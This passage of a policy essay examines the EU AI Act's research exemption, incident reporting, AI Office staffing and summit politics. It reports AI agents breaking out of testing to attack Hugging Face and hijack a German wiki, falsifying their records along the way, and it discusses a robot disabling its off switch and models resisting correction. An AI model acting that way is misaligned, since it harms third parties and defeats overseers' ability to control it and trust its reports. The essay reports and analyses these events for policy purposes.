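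The Commission told the news service MLex (2026) that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that officials would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP who had helped negotiate the Act, replied that this would not give companies legal certainty. He said the Act would need updating if the exemption covered a model that broke out of a test. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that nobody could read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that starts operating in the real world.

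The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which makes Uuk's reading appealing. However, the Act defines such a test as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to attack Hugging Face. Read literally, the limit applies to a company that carefully plans a trial in public but not to one whose model gets out by accident, which the legislators are unlikely to have wanted.

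*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the attackers as agents built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI had to assess and reduce Sol's systemic risks, and the Commission could base a case on that model alone.

By early September, officials had sent questions to more than 30 AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The original report, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), described the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape.

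On 4 December Bloomberg reported, and Reuters repeated, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published two days later. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials had asked for information and were assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to them.

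The duty to report incidents has a similar weakness. OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue in Lawfare's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases. OpenAI later filed another report after its agents hijacked a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* pointed out that nobody had explained which obligation applied.

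Under the Code of Practice, a company has five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm. No deadline clearly applies when a model does something nobody intended but causes no measurable damage. People who worry about loss of control would especially want to hear about such cases, because they give warning of the problem before it does much harm.

### Would anyone have closed the exemption?

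If European roboethicists had engaged with alignment arguments, they might have objected to the research exemption before the Act passed. The robot in the off-switch calculation would disable its switch even in the workshop, before anyone had bought it, so the danger begins once the machine is capable enough. Lagodinsky reached the same view after the incidents, saying that the risk "materializes with technological availability".

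A law can cover what happens inside a laboratory. California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. But California's legislators wrote it almost two years after the EU's negotiators had finished, when many more people were discussing internal use.

There were also respectable reasons for the exemption. The legislators justified it in recital 25 by citing the freedom of science and their wish not to undermine research. The EU passed the Act mainly under its power to regulate the single market, which makes the moment of sale a natural place for regulation to start. Even the Future of Life Institute, which knew the alignment argument well, had asked in 2022 for outside checks before sale but not before internal use.

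The legislators had another opportunity to act on 8 July 2026, seven months after Pistillo's memorandum, when they adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which simplified parts of the Act. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 2 Scope* has several changes, but both research exemptions are unchanged. Hugging Face disclosed the attack eight days after the adoption. Lawyers and AI researchers had by then discussed the problem in print, but knowing the argument was evidently not enough to make the legislators act.

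Of the four ways the gap may have harmed policy, coverage is still the most plausible. The alignment argument makes the exemption look dangerous, while someone who thinks of AI as a product that hurts its users would see it as harmless. In 2021 roboethicists could have made that argument to officials who had little reason to think of it themselves.

### Late rules and later powers

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and negotiators reached political agreement about 32 months later, in December 2023. The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models for another 32 months, until 2 August 2026. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, officials could only ask OpenAI for information, because their power to demand it began 17 days later.

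Roboethicists could hardly have shortened the second period. The negotiators had already agreed on the duties and wanted to give companies and the new AI Office time to prepare.

They might have helped with the first. OpenAI had presented GPT-3 in mid-2020, almost a year before the proposal, so officials who had thought about machines without a fixed purpose could have written a section on them from the start. But the Act was negotiated as a whole, and governments and MEPs also had to settle other disputes, such as when the police may use facial recognition. An earlier text on models would have brought the law forward only if the dispute over models was delaying it.

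Researchers from Cambridge and Valencia had also advised officials on the subject in 2021. But theirs was one submission among many, and an established European field with professors, research projects and seats in the expert group would have been harder to ignore. Roboethicists might therefore have saved some time, though "a few months" is a guess.

The final stage was clearly rushed. The negotiators took their wording about control from a declaration that was five weeks old, and the Commission published the final Code of Practice only 23 days before companies had to meet the duties it explains. The haste may not have done lasting damage, because the legislators left most of the detail to the Code, and experts can revise a code more easily than Parliament can amend a law.

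Waiting had an advantage, because early rules might have been the wrong ones and the EU would then have had to replace them. In 2021 legislators would have written rules with GPT-3 in mind, a model that could not carry out long tasks on its own. The Council's 2022 version of the AI Act would have extended requirements for high-risk products to models, which would have done little to stop models from deceiving people or resisting correction.

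### Staff and money

The Commission can only learn whether a model tends to resist correction if someone tests it, and Britain has more people who can do that. The AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the British government, employs over 100 technical staff. It studies how well models behave as people intend, whether they can copy themselves, and how to control a model that is somewhat misaligned.

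The AI Office's safety unit has over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave this figure in reply to a Polish MEP.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 140, over 40 of them in the safety unit | Over 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations |
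| Starting budget | €46.5 million | £100 million |
| Latest expansion | About 40 more posts expected in 2027 | An extra £120 million |
| How it gets access to models | Legal demands, with fines for refusal | Cooperation with the companies |

The starting budgets come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Britain's science ministry, DSIT (2025), planned £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread evenly over those four years, the addition would raise the institute's budget to about £90 million a year.

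The comparison is rough because the two bodies do different jobs. The institute does research and advises ministers, while the AI Office enforces a law and can call on outside experts. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the expert panel has 60 members and that the two units responsible for compliance and for the risks of advanced models employ 71 people. The 40 extra posts would bring these units to about 111. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph also considers the Office badly under-resourced.

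Roboethics does not explain the shortage well. Transformer reported in 2025 that the Office still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. EU institutions normally hire only citizens of member countries, which excludes most British specialists. The British institute recruited its leaders largely from outside ethics. Its chief technology officer had led a team at OpenAI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, a British intelligence agency.

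Roboethicists could have helped by training people. The robotics laboratories in Pisa and Barcelona had engineers who understood planning and control, and European grants might have paid for doctorates on how to specify a robot's objective or keep it correctable. Ten years of such work might have produced a few dozen specialists. Some would have left for AI companies, but the safety unit has little more than 40 people, so even ten more would have mattered.

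### Who set the agenda at the summits?

Governments held three large AI summits between November 2023 and February 2025, and the hosts largely chose what to discuss. Britain focused the first, at Bletchley Park, on frontier risk, the danger of severe harm from the most capable models. It co-hosted the next summit with South Korea in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish how they would handle severe risks. France ran the Paris summit with India and gave more attention to investment, jobs and public uses of AI. Startups Magazine reported that Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris agreement, citing national security and global governance.

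France therefore did set the agenda once, and used it to broaden the subject. The French government wanted to attract investment and promote its own AI companies, which explains its choices better than anything roboethicists wrote or failed to write. Someone who worries about loss of control may still see the broader agenda as a setback.

The EU itself took part in international work on AI safety. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, and the AI Office represents the Commission in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, according to the OECD. The Commission also persuaded most of the leading AI companies to sign its Code of Practice, which gives it more influence over their work than a summit declaration would.

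Nothing suggests that more engaged roboethicists would have changed which countries hosted the summits. Britain held the first one because Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted it to lead on AI safety. The evidence for a loss of influence through roboethics is the weakest of the four.

### The case that the gap cost little

The EU adopted binding rules on frontier risk before countries where the alignment argument was better known. When its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, neither Britain, the home of Bostrom's institute and the Cambridge centre, nor the US federal government had a comparable law. This is some evidence that ignorance of the argument did not badly damage European policy, although three governments are too few to prove anything and the EU regulates most products more readily than the other two.

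The rules also carry large fines. Christoph calculates that the maximum for a company like Alphabet, Google's parent, would exceed €9 billion. The Commission can fine a company 1% of its worldwide turnover just for withholding information. It imposes these fines itself, which avoids the delays that have slowed data protection law, where enforcement is split among 27 national authorities.

Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office can do no more than impose fines and cannot restrict models on the European market. He seems to be wrong about restriction, since Article 93 gives the Commission that power. His sounder objection is that removing a model from the market may achieve little if people can still find it online.

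The EU did need the alignment argument for some of this, and it got the argument from others, through the Bletchley Declaration and the experts who wrote the Code. The delay did harm, but the gap in one European field mattered less once people elsewhere had published arguments the EU could use.

The human oversight, traceability and accountability that roboethicists promoted are also useful against loss of control. In October 2026 Virkkunen said that the AI Office's requests to companies covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used. The Office has also opened a whistleblower channel, a form of accountability roboethicists would recognise, through which employees of AI companies could warn it about a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

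Those tools have limits when a machine works against them, as the agents did when they falsified their records. Roboethicists could have kept their methods but would have had to add to them.

Money and national interest probably influenced the Act more than ethics did. France, Germany and Italy came close to removing the binding duties for models in November 2023. The French government said it needed changes to keep French AI independent, and the three governments did not base their case on loss of control being science fiction. Mistral, the company France was defending, then signed a development deal with Microsoft. According to Brussels Signal's *French AI push will cost €5 billion a year, report finds* (2024), one insider described MEPs as "furious". A minister who wants to protect a national company has that motive regardless of what roboethicists have published.

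The later history of the Act supports this. In July 2026, the EU amended it to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, partly to help European companies. These rules cover many of the subjects roboethicists had studied most. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to AI inside regulated products, such as surgical robots, from August 2028. By August 2028, the EU will have been enforcing its rules on general-purpose models for two years. Those rules cover the danger that roboethicists left out.
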